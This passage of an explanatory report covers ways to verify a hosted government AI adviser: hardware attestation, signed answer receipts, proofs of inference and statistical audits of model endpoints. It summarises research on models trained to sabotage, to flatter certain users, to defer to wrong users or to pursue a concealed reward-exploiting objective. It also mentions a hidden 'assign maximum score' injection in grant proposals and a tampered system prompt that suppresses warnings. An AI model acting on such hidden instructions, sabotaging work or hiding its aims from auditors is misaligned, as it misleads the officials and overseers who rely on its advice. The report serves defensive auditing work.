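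In Apple's service, by contrast, Apple alone approves the software, even on Google's machines. When Apple announced the service, the security firm Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. With the move to Google Cloud, Apple has partly answered this objection by requiring at least two independent vendors to vouch for components that could be used to steal data, and by keeping a public ledger of the hardware. But neither measure gives outsiders a say in which software Apple approves.

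#### Hosting secret questions

A cabinet will not send its papers to an outside body that can read them. Encryption between the minister's computer and the trusted execution environment solves much of this problem, because the custodian can run the adviser without seeing the questions or the answers. According to Cohere, the operator can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they use. A currency trader who learned that a government had sent a burst of long questions one night might guess that it was about to devalue.

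Encryption also makes it harder for a custodian to bias the advice by running a question several times and passing on the most agreeable answer. A custodian who cannot read the answers can select them only by features such as length. This can still do some harm, because the shortest answer may well be the one that leaves out a warning.

Secrecy makes auditing harder, however. Apple left general-purpose logging out of its servers so that staff could not read users' data, and an adviser built the same way would leave no record of its answers for auditors. The auditors could instead submit test questions, but a dishonest custodian could send those to an unaltered server and the minister's questions to an altered one. Attestation would expose the altered server to anyone who checked, but the minister's office might not check.

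Apple's design includes a precaution against this. Requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides where they come from, and Apple's system routes each one without information identifying the user who sent it. If an adviser used the same arrangement, the custodian would find it difficult to tell an auditor's question from the minister's. This anonymity is useful even though it is imperfect. Dittmar and colleagues found that the server processing a request receives enough information to link it to others from the same device, but Apple limits that information to that server.

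### Costs

The checks can be fast. The relay by Xie and colleagues added about six milliseconds to each request on a rented Amazon server with two virtual processor cores and three gigabytes of memory, which is negligible next to the time a model needs to write a briefing. However, the relay only passed requests to models elsewhere, so the measurement does not include the delay from running a model in a protected GPU. Data must be encrypted as it moves between the processor and the GPU, and a custodian would need to measure the resulting delay with its own model and typical documents.

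Staff may cost more than computing, because someone has to inspect each release, reproduce the build, maintain the log and decide whether to approve urgent security updates. If an adviser's prompt changes twice a year and its software changes every week, most of this work will go into the software.

A weaker model would be another drawback, because it would give the principal a reason to use a different one. Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's service between December 2025 and early March 2026 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 16.7 to 22.8 per cent higher, depending on how the researchers prompted Apple's model. Attestation did not cause that gap, and Apple has since used the technology behind Gemini to build its new models. A custodian may have to make similar agreements with leading developers, and encrypted weights could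 help persuade them to agree.

### Limits

Trusting chip makers also means trusting software that customers cannot read. Some of the low-level software in Cohere's service is closed, so customers can confirm that it is genuine and check its version, but cannot inspect its code. Using chips from several makers reduces dependence on any one of them, but Husain and Nguyen point out that users then have to trust more companies and supply chains.

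Attestation confirms that approved code is running, but that code may contain mistakes. Old versions are a particular problem because a version with a known flaw still has a valid measurement and a permanent entry in the log. The custodian therefore needs a separate list of withdrawn versions, and the key service has to stop giving them the key. Otherwise someone could tamper with the adviser by going back to a version whose flaw allows it.

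Researchers have also shown that someone with physical possession of a server can undermine attestation, so it matters who holds the machines. Apple tries to limit the damage by making it hard to route a particular user's requests to a compromised server. This works best with many servers and millions of users. A cabinet's adviser might run on one or two machines, so anyone who compromised one would know whose questions it handled.

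The custodian can also switch the adviser off, because encryption protects the questions and answers but doesn't keep the service running. A principal who dislikes the advice might find it easier to have the custodian's budget cut than to tamper with the prompt. If the custodian published a record of when the service was available, the public would notice an outage more easily than a sentence missing from a secret briefing.

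Reading the code does not reveal everything the model will do, because its behaviour also depends on billions of weights. Nobody can inspect those line by line, as they can the relay's 851 lines of code, so a slant that the developer trained into the model would show only in its answers.

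## An attested grant evaluator and proofs for single answers

Attestation lets a customer check which software a server is running when they connect to it. But someone who reads a briefing three months later needs to know whether it came from the approved adviser and whether anyone has changed it since. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 attach a signed record, or *receipt*, to each answer so that readers can check this.

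The proposed system closest to a hosted government adviser is for evaluating research grants. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a funding agency that uses a language model to score proposals before a human panel decides. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring rubric secret, because applicants who knew them could write for the model instead of improving their science. But a rejected applicant may reasonably ask whether the agency used the rubric it had adopted. Bicakci proposes using attestation to confirm that it did, without showing the applicant the rubric.

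### The grant evaluator

The design has four parties: the applicant, the agency, the model's provider (which may be the agency itself) and an independent auditor or appeals board. A proposal goes through five steps:

1. The agency takes a fingerprint of the submitted file, reduces the file to its visible text and takes a fingerprint of that too. It removes hidden characters and comments, and lists anything suspicious in a report.
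2. A trusted execution environment starts, and the hardware measures the software, weights, rubric and prompt template. An outside verifier compares the measurement with a *reference manifest*, a list of approved fingerprints that the agency signed and placed in a transparency log when it adopted the policy.
3. The model reads the rubric and the cleaned proposal, then writes scores, reasons and a list of weaknesses.
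4. Before the result leaves the protected environment, the software signs a bundle. It contains the output, the measurement, a timestamp from an outside authority, and fingerprints of the original file, the cleaned text, the model's full input and its output.
5. The agency stores the bundle in an append-only log and gives it to the panel, which makes the decision and records where it disagrees with the model.

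The bundle would expose an official who changed a score afterwards, or an agency that used a rubric other than the approved one. The protected environment also keeps the cloud company from reading the weights and rubric. Bicakci is less confident about hidden instructions in proposals, such as "assign maximum score" in white text on a white page, because the cleaning step will not catch every new trick. Secrecy is the defence against applicants who tailor their proposals to the model, but they could still learn something from which projects are funded.

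Someone might also cut passages from a proposal before the model reads it. To detect this, Bicakci has the auditor compare the fingerprint in the bundle with the file in the agency's submission system. It would be better to compare it with the applicant's own copy, since an agency that altered the file on arrival could store the altered version. Similarly, an audit office whose reports go to a cabinet's AI adviser should keep its own fingerprints of those reports.

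The grant evaluator is only a proposal, with no prototype or measurements. Bicakci also points out that an agency that maintains its own manifest has a conflict of interest, because it decides what counts as the correct configuration. It could approve a worse rubric and still pass every check. The log would show that a fingerprint had changed, but the public could not see what had changed in the rubric, because the rubric is secret. Bicakci would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a consortium to keep the manifest. A government adviser has an advantage here because its custodian can publish most of the instructions in full.

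### Tying one answer to its configuration

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system that produces receipts of this kind. After the model has answered, software inside the trusted execution environment computes

receipt = sign(hash(system prompt, input record, model record, answer), nonce)

The input and model records are signed fingerprints of the private inputs and the weights. The nonce is again a fresh random number from whoever will check the receipt.

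Suppose a custodian has published the instruction "state your objections", and someone with access to the server changes it to "state objections if asked". The cabinet secretariat, which in this example sends the ministers' questions to the adviser, requests a briefing on the rail project. The briefing comes back without a warning about cost, because nobody asked for objections. The secretariat's checking program compares the receipt with the custodian's published fingerprints and its own copies of the question and answer. The values here are invented:

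| Item | Expected | In the receipt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3fa2… | 3fa2… | Match |
| System prompt | 88c4… | e01b… | **No match** |
| Question | 5d70… | 5d70… | Match |
| Answer | c91e… | c91e… | Match |
| Random number | 2207… | 2207… | Match |

The program rejects the briefing but cannot show how the instruction changed, so someone has to ask the custodian. A test question might not have revealed the change, because the adviser would have given an auditor its objections on request under either instruction.

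Hiding the change is difficult. Editing the fingerprint in the receipt breaks the signature, and reusing last week's receipt fails because it has the wrong random number. Software rewritten to report the old fingerprint would have a different measurement.

Duddu and He sign one combined fingerprint, which would show that something had changed but not what. Listing the parts separately, as in the table, adds only about a hundred bytes.

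These receipts add very little computing time. On a server with one NVIDIA H100 GPU in its protected mode, fingerprinting a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters took about a minute and was done only once, at startup. After that, hardware attestation added less than 0.2 per cent to the running time. Duddu and He also cite benchmarks in which the protected mode itself slowed models by less than 7 per cent.

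Their system also makes it harder for a host who cannot read the answers to select them by length. The model always generates the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software removes the padding afterwards.

### A common format for receipts

Receipts would be easier to check if all suppliers used the same format. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft comes from one company, Cyntrisec, and is not an adopted standard. Each receipt has 16 required fields, including fingerprints of the model's weights, the request and the response, and checkers must reject any receipt with an unknown field.

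Unlike Duddu and He's receipt, Tsyrulnikov's does not record the system prompt separately. Its request fingerprint covers whatever the operator's software treats as the request. If that is only the secretariat's question, the receipt in the rail example would match on weights, question and answer even though the instruction had changed. The checker would detect the change only if the prompt were part of the measured software and the checker also compared that measurement. Tsyrulnikov lists separate fingerprints for the prompt, retrieved documents and tool results as candidates for a later version.

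The draft also covers only the processor's attestation, so the checker has to verify the GPU separately. It refers to an attestation that the server usually produces at startup, which does not prove when the server wrote a particular answer. The random number proves freshness only to the person who chose it, so an auditor a year later needs an outside log that dated the receipt at the time.

Missing receipts are a bigger problem for advice. A server could answer the same question five times and pass on only the mildest answer, with its valid receipt. Tsyrulnikov's receipts carry sequence numbers, but these restart with the server, and compromised software can fake them. A custodian could require the adviser to log every receipt before releasing the answer. Auditors would then notice if an office asked an identical question five times, because the request fingerprints would match, but the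 office could avoid detection by changing a single comma each time, which would change the fingerprint.

*AEX* protects against two other kinds of tampering. The client can have the signature cover the absence of a field, so an intermediary cannot add instructions there undetected. When an answer arrives in pieces, each piece changes a running value, much as each component changes a measurement. If someone cuts the last paragraph of a briefing, where the caveats often are, the final value no longer matches the signed one.

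### Proofs for filters and test scores

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* reports tests of a method for proving that a filter ran. The developer places an open-source filter in a trusted execution environment and then loads a private AI agent behind it. The researchers tried this on an Amazon server with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1. They altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the checks caught every change.

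Filtering and answering took 25 to 38 per cent longer than on an ordinary server. Signing added a tenth of a second, and checking the signature took about five milliseconds. Because the protected environment needed far more memory, the server cost 18.5 times as much, but at about 19 cents an hour instead of one, the expense would be trivial for a cabinet.

The proof shows that the filter ran, but the filter may still make mistakes. In the same tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that flags unsafe text, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples. A malicious developer can also test harmful text against the public filter until some gets through. The researchers give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while showing them a valid proof, and they warn developers not to advertise the proof as a guarantee of safety. This design would not be enough for a government adviser,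 because the system prompt is in the private part of the agent, which the hardware does not measure. The proof would therefore still be valid after the change to "state objections if asked".

Duddu and He's system also signs a filter's verdict and any rewritten text separately, so a reader can tell when software has rewritten the model's answer. An auditor with access to both versions can check whether the rewriting removed an objection.

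*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link each answer to the test score of the model that produced it. A developer loads secret weights into a trusted execution environment and an auditor loads a secret test, without either seeing what the other has loaded. The software runs the test and publishes the score in a transparency log, together with fingerprints of the model and the test. When someone later uses the model, a receipt ties the answer to the audited weights and their score.

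A custodian could have the adviser tested on how often it objects to flawed plans and send the result with the minister's briefing. The score would apply only to the system prompt used in the test, so the receipt would have to cover that prompt as well. Schnabl and colleagues also let an auditor test a compressed copy of a model while users talk to the full version. In their experiments, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full version, so a score for one may not hold for the other.

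The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on CPUs, because Amazon's protected environment could not use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report prices per 100,000 tokens of $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on an unprotected CPU and $0.12 on a GPU. The protected version therefore cost about 2.2 times as much as the unprotected CPU and 48 times as much as the GPU. They give the second ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the unprotected CPU with the GPU. At 1.84 tokens a second, the prototype would take about 12 minutes to write a 1,000-word briefing. Duddu and He's results show that most of this expense came from the hardware, and a custodian starting today would use protected GPUs.

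### Committing to secret weights

A developer may accept receipts but refuse to publish its model's weights. It can instead publish a *commitment*, a value that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. The simplest commitment is a fingerprint of the weights file. The trusted execution environment checks the file against this fingerprint whenever the adviser starts.

In practice, nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint. However, someone who already has a file can check whether it matches, which would reveal that a supposedly original model was an exact copy of a public one. Adding a secret random string before computing the fingerprint, as for an on-or-off setting, would prevent this check.

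Mathematical proofs without trusted hardware need a commitment that the developer can open in small parts. The developer splits the weights into blocks and publishes a single root hash, as in a transparency log. A proof can then reveal a few blocks along with the hashes that connect them to the root. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes proofs of this type, which are fast but include some of the weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, estimates that a different system would leak a secret model after about 20,000 proofs if it repeatedly opened the same commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) avoids the leak by checking the opened parts inside a second proof, so outsiders learn which positions it checked but not their contents.

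The developer prepares such a commitment only once per model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that this takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters for models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a model with 400 billion parameters would take 14 to 16 hours.

### Proofs that do not depend on a chip maker

A *zero-knowledge proof* of inference would remove the need to trust chip makers' keys. It proves mathematically that an answer came from running the committed weights on a particular input, and reveals nothing else about the weights. Roughly, the prover writes the model's calculations as equations, and the checker tests combinations of them at random points, a test that a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

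In April 2026 Bicakci considered such proofs prohibitively expensive for large language models, and results from older systems support that view. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that zkLLM, one of those systems, took 249 to 341 times as long as ordinary inference on a model with 7 billion parameters. By November, Solberg had proved the output of Qwen2.5-32B, a public model more than four times as large, in 41 to 50 times the ordinary running time. A request of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on a single processor core. A ministry that requests a few dozen briefings a week could easily afford this.

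Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they suit models with public weights. Solberg also had to convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals and the results vary slightly between machines. The converted Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. On two standard tests, converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

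Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as concurrent work, does hide the weights and can handle Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters. But it does not check how the system chose among possible next words or whether the answer was cut short. Solberg's system checks both. It derives the random choices from a number supplied by the client, so the host cannot generate five answers to one request and pick the mildest. The client can still ask again with a new number.

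The computer that produces the proof has to read the question, so a cabinet that wants to hide its questions from the custodian would still need a trusted execution environment or its own machines. Proofs would make the second option more attractive, because a ministry could run a public model itself and prove to the audit office that it had used the published instructions. The custodian could then control the list of approved configurations without running any servers.

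### Models as trusted third parties

A model in a protected environment can also mediate between people who do not trust each other. In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (March 2025), Schneier gave the example of two parties who want to know which of their business plans is riskier without showing each other the plans. They agree on a model, give it both plans, take the answer and delete the model. Schneier called the idea "still mostly science fiction today", but by September 2026 Duddu and He had a working prototype for similar tasks.

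This could help auditors check whether warnings are disappearing from secret briefings that they may not be allowed to read. The cabinet and the audit office could agree on a second model that reads the briefings inside the protected environment and releases only a number, such as how many of the month's briefings on approved projects mentioned cost.

The count would be only as reliable as the second model. Duddu and He used a model to look for leaked secrets in other models' answers. It did well in most tests, but in the worst one, with 200 records, it flagged 19 harmless answers and missed 12 leaks. The parties could first test the second model on old briefings and publish its error rate with the count.

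### Genuine receipts for bad advice

Tsyrulnikov warns that a correct model fingerprint does not show that the model is correct, unbiased or safe. Bicakci cites a study which found that language models' scores partly agreed with experts' judgements but also varied with a proposal's framing, its length and signs of the applicant's institution. If the grant evaluator marks down an applicant because of an obscure university, the applicant will receive a valid bundle with the unfair score. If the rubric itself is bad, the bundle will still prove that the agency applied it faithfully.

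Poor information can pass the checks too. Suppose the rail adviser's document collection includes the spring cost forecast but not the much higher autumn one. The adviser reports that the project is within budget, and the receipt correctly ties the answer to the approved collection. Duddu and He can prove that a model has gone through every document in a collection, which would stop someone from skipping the audit office's report. With their small models, this takes two to three seconds a document, or 16 to 27 minutes for 500 documents. But the proof covers only documents in the collection, so it cannot make up for the missing autumn forecast.

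A receipt is still useful when someone challenges the advice. If the applicant appeals, the agency cannot blame an outdated model or a mistaken rubric, because the bundle identifies the model and rubric used. The appeals board can rerun the same configuration on the proposal with a famous university's name in place of the real one. A single rerun would prove little because, as Tsyrulnikov notes, large models on GPUs do not reproduce their outputs exactly. The board would need to run both versions many times and check whether the scores differ by more than chance.

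## Testing commercial models against a reference: divergence audits

A company that rents out an AI model may offer no attestation, so customers can examine only the model's output. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to detect hidden changes to a model from its output alone. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints (each being one model offered by one company) from nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run the genuine versions themselves for comparison. Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from the genuine model's by more than chance would explain.

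The samples were small. The researchers gave each of the four Llama models 25 prompts, each asking it to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article, and collected about 10 answers per prompt. They also gave the two smaller models 20 programming tasks and 20 general instructions. Each of these audits cost less than a dollar.

Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. One of its Llama models differed from Meta's version about as much as another company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. When the researchers asked for the continuation of a reference to a book of film interviews, Meta's version invented varied details. No single Perplexity answer would have looked suspicious, but all three that the researchers printed began with the same publisher and year.

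Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no company learned of the results before publication.

### How the test works

The test asks whether answers from the two systems resemble each other as much as answers from the same system do. Let x and x′ be two answers from the reference model to the same prompt, and y and y′ two answers from the endpoint. The function k scores how similar two texts are, and E stands for the average over many pairs. The squared *maximum mean discrepancy* is then

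MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

If both systems are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. The version of k that worked best for Gao and her co-authors compares two texts position by position and counts the matches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model's answers match each other at 30 per cent of positions, the endpoint's answers match each other at 50 per cent, and answers from different systems match at 32 per cent. The discrepancy is then 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.16.

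The discrepancy between two samples from the same model is rarely exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a discrepancy chance can produce. The auditor can estimate this by repeatedly pooling all the answers, splitting them at random into two groups and recalculating the discrepancy. If only 4 of 1,000 such shuffles give a discrepancy at least as large as the original, the *p-value* is about 0.004, and chance is a poor explanation. Some suppliers reveal the probabilities that a model assigns to the first word of its answer, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies the same shuffling to these.

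A *false alarm* occurs when the test flags a system that has not changed. The test's *power* is the probability that it flags a system that has changed. Auditors choose the false-alarm rate in advance, and a lower rate means less power unless they collect more answers. Gao and colleagues used a rate of 5 per cent in simulations with compressed and watermarked models, where their test had a median power of 77.4 per cent. They used 1 per cent for the commercial endpoints. If auditors test an adviser every month, an honest custodian has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year at the 5 per cent rate (1 − 0.95¹²), compared with 11 per cent at the 1 per cent rate.

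The simulations also showed that further training changes a model's answers on unrelated subjects. After only 42 training steps on programming examples, the test could detect the change more than half the time using Wikipedia prompts. An audit might therefore detect that someone had retrained an adviser to be agreeable about railways, even if it asked only about other subjects.

### Honest differences between machines

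Two copies of a model can also give different answers when no one has tampered with either. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next word, and produced 80 different texts. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and the order depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. Ordinary bugs cause larger differences. Anthropic took weeks to notice one that kept its models from choosing the most likely words, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

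Karvonen and colleagues remove most of the randomness by having the supplier and the auditor share a *seed*, a number from which both can generate the same random choices. The supplier's software adds random numbers to the model's scores for the possible next tokens and picks the token with the highest total. The auditor repeats the calculation and measures how far each token in the answer scored below the highest total. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when the supplier was honest. With 300 tokens of text, the method could almost perfectly detect a model with weights compressed to four bits each.

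A custodian could give its auditors the seeds, but commercial suppliers often don't offer them or document their other settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore test an endpoint against a whole range of honest settings:

1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. A genuine copy of the model calculates how surprising each answer is.
3. The auditor adjusts the copy's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, to fit the whole batch. This absorbs most settings that make all the answers slightly more or less surprising.
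4. The auditor counts the answers that remain extremely surprising and compares the count with a threshold. The threshold comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 permitted combinations of settings.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of no more than 6.9 per cent on 26 honest endpoints. The researchers then simulated *dilution*, in which a supplier answers only some requests with a different model, in this case one in ten. In substitution, the supplier swaps the model on every request. The test detected the dilution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. The requests cost less than 16 cents per audit.

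In the same comparison, the older test by Gao and colleagues, adapted to accept the same range of honest settings, never detected the dilution. The method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks where an endpoint's answer ranks among many answers from the genuine model, also failed to detect it. Neither result contradicts the 2024 findings, which concerned endpoints that had changed every answer. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer, the test by Mei and colleagues caught it in at most 7 per cent of audits with longer answers.

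Auditors who only want to know whether something has changed since last week can use a cheaper method that requires only one token per request. At the lowest temperature, a model returns its most likely next token, or one of the top tokens if several tie. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes recording those tokens for a set of prompts and watching for new ones, which show that something has changed but not why.

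*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints from three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. Eleven endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical questions fell from 84 per cent through Google to about 37 per cent through the resellers. The researchers treat this drop separately from the question of identity, because an unreliable connection could also produce bad answers.

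### Whether the adviser still objects

A government needs to know whether its adviser is the right model and whether it objects as often as it should. The answer can be yes to one question and no to the other. Moving the adviser to new hardware might change thousands of words without removing a single warning. The minister's line about settled decisions might remove most warnings about the rail project but leave every answer about Wikipedia unchanged.

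Mei and colleagues found that audits detect some hidden instructions far more often than others. Audits flagged one endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt 79 per cent of the time with short answers and 99 per cent with longer ones. For another, which also compressed the model and ignored the requested temperature, the rates were 0.4 and 52.5 per cent. These rates don't show whether the added text made the model more agreeable, which auditors have to test by asking it for advice and counting its objections.

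Here is such a count with invented numbers. The auditors write 400 scenarios, each a plan with some background documents and a request for advice. They give a random 200 to the reference model, which objects in 62 per cent of them (124), and another 200 to the adviser, which objects in 41 per cent (82). Together the systems object in 206 of 400 scenarios, or 51.5 per cent. If both really objected at that rate, the typical gap between two samples of this size would be

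standard error = √(0.515 × 0.485 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.05

and the observed gap is more than four times as large:

z = (0.62 − 0.41) / 0.05 ≈ 4.2

Chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in 30,000 audits. The true difference probably lies between 11 and 31 percentage points.

The auditors could learn more by giving both systems the same 200 scenarios, because any adviser would object to some plans. They would then count only the scenarios in which one system objects and the other doesn't. If the reference model alone objects in 48 scenarios and the adviser alone in 6, z is (48 − 6) / √(48 + 6), or about 5.7, although the overall objection rates are still 62 and 41 per cent.

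Smaller changes take more scenarios to detect. If the adviser's true rate were 55 per cent instead of 62, an audit with 200 separate scenarios for each system would detect the difference only about 30 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require nearly 800 scenarios for each system. Putting the same scenario to the adviser ten times is a poor substitute for using ten different scenarios, because the ten answers will be much alike.

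An overall rate can also hide a change that affects one subject. Suppose 20 of each system's 200 scenarios concern projects the government has already approved. The reference model objects in 12 of those and the adviser in only 1, while they each object in 112 of the other 180. The overall rates are 62 and 56.5 per cent, and chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one among approved projects less than once in 1,000 audits. Auditors should therefore decide in advance which subjects to examine separately. If they search through 20 subjects afterwards at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, they can expect one to look suspicious by chance.

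Anthropic ran into the same problem with averages. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, graded them and summarised the results. Its averages and summaries exposed only one saboteur, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways and this obscured the clear cases of sabotage. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring conversations correctly identified all five models in two hours. Auditors of a government adviser should read its worst answers as well as count objections.

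### Choosing scenarios and grading objections

The scenarios should resemble the requests the adviser actually gets. The saboteurs in Anthropic's experiment behaved almost normally on tasks that looked unlike the company's own work, so general test questions would have revealed little. Auditors could start from old briefing requests and change the names and figures, since the model may have learned from its training data how a famous project turned out. Some plans should contain a serious flaw that experts have agreed on beforehand, and others should be sound, so that an adviser can't get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

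A model's answers may also depend on who appears to be asking. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator look for them. One behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary chats. It succeeded in 29 of 32 runs when it had a tool that made two of the models write the user's messages, because the models wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic. An adviser could similarly be candid with auditors and agreeable with the minister, so some audit scenarios should appear to come from the minister's office.

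Other scenarios should continue after the first answer. Another hidden behaviour was deferring to users who are wrong. The investigator found it in 17 of 64 runs using only ordinary chats, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read a set of longer test conversations. In the rail example, the auditor might reply to a cost warning with "the Treasury has looked at this already" and see whether the adviser withdraws the warning without any new evidence.

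Graders then need a rule for what counts as an objection. For a scenario in which the forecast cost of a railway has risen a third above its approved budget, the rule might work like this:

| Adviser's answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| "The forecast is now a third over budget. I would not sign the next contract until the Treasury has reviewed it." | Objection |
| "The forecast is now a third over budget, but the project is approved, so this briefing covers the timetable." | Mentions the problem without objecting |
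| "Large rail projects often cost more than expected." | General caveat, no objection |
| "The project is on course." | No objection |

The middle two grades matter because a tampered adviser may still mention risks, but in a form that nobody needs to act on. A grader who only counted mentions of risk would find no change.

A language model can do most of the grading. Sheshadri and colleagues had a model score answers from 0 to 10 for the behaviour being tested, and counted those that scored 5 or more. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent could write such tests, and that 88 per cent of them distinguished models with an implanted behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours, and a gradual softening of objections could easily be one of those.

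Auditors should hide from both human and AI graders which system wrote each answer. People should also regrade a sample, because grading errors can distort the comparison. If the grader misses a fifth of all objections in both systems, the rates of 62 and 41 per cent become about 50 and 33, and the gap shrinks from 21 points to 17. If it mainly misses politely worded objections and the adviser is the politer system, the gap will look too large.

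The scenarios, like the exact thresholds in the adviser's prompt, should stay secret, with only a hash published. Once the auditors retire the scenarios, they can release them so that others can check the grading.

### Who picks the reference model

Whoever picks the reference model can largely decide the result. An adviser that objects in 41 per cent of scenarios would fail against a reference that objects in 62 per cent and easily pass against one that objects in 43 per cent. A minister's office that chose the auditors would have a reason to want the reference that objects less often, while a political opponent might prefer one that objects in nearly every scenario.

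Treutlein and colleagues saw how much the choice of reference matters. Their harmless models misbehaved more than the commercial version of Claude at the time. All three saboteurs would have stood out from the commercial version on their scores alone, but so would the harmless models. Two of the saboteurs looked normal when compared with the harmless models.

The auditors should therefore name the reference before they see any answers and explain the choice. Several references are better than one because they reveal different things. A copy of the adviser's own model, run under the published configuration, is best for detecting secret changes. The adviser's recorded answers from its first month show whether it has drifted, and a model from another developer may expose a slant in the weights.

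A commercial reference can also disappear. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of how long fairness audits of commercial models stay valid, compared models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek with their successors a year later. Only OpenAI's original was still available for testing on the same day as its successor, so for the others the study could not separate the effect of the new model from that of the passing year. Google also replaced the model behind the name gemini-3.7-flash between two rounds of testing, and documented the change. An auditor who had kept using that name would have been comparing the adviser with a different model. The audit office can avoid this by storing the weights of a public model on its own disks, although that model will gradually fall behind the adviser.

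#### When permitted settings cause the gap

A gap between the adviser and the reference model does not prove tampering. The custodian may have published an instruction to keep caveats short, or given the adviser documents that the reference model lacks. Auditors can look for the cause by adding the adviser's published settings to the reference model one at a time. With invented figures:

| System | Scenarios with objections |
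|---|---|
| Reference model with a neutral prompt | 62% |
| Reference model with the adviser's published prompt | 45% |
| The same, with the adviser's documents | 42% |
| Adviser | 41% |

Most of the gap appears when the auditors add the published prompt. The last two steps are small enough to be due to chance. The prompt removes more than a quarter of the objections, and the audit office can now ask the custodian to change it. Nobody has tampered with the adviser. If the reference model had still objected in 60 per cent of scenarios with the same prompt and documents, the auditors would have had good reason to look for an unpublished change.

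Auditors must also decide which technical settings to accept. Mei and colleagues accepted settings that discourage a model from repeating words, because honest suppliers use them. Otherwise, their test would have raised a false alarm in 27 per cent of short-answer audits of the model developer's own endpoint. But each setting that auditors accept gives a dishonest supplier more room to cheat. Karvonen and colleagues found that one widely used program for running models changed a Qwen model's answers about as much as a form of compression they wanted to detect. They left the program out of their main comparison and concluded that users must decide which differences they can accept. A custodian can reduce the differences that auditors must accept by publishing its exact software and settings, which leaves only rounding to allow for.

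### Biases that both models share

If the adviser and the reference model both object in 41 per cent of scenarios, z is zero, even if a good adviser would object in 62 per cent. This could happen if both developers trained their models to please users, or if both models learned from the same optimistic reports about railways. Choosing a reference model from another developer helps only if that developer did not make the same mistake. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually write more alike than models of the same size from different families, so a larger model from the adviser's own developer would be a weak check.

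Scenarios with a known flaw give auditors a standard that does not depend on another model. If experts agree that a forecast omits the cost of land, auditors can count how often each system identifies the omission. This works for arithmetic errors and missing evidence, but less well for questions such as whether a railway is worth its cost, because the experts may disagree or share the models' bias.

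Auditors can also investigate a model for hidden aims without comparing it with anything. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way training rewards answers. It then asked four teams that did not know the objective to find it. Three succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

Later that year Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent. A single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The key tools were a search of the training data and methods for examining the model's internal calculations. A custodian that rents a closed commercial model would have neither unless the developer cooperated.

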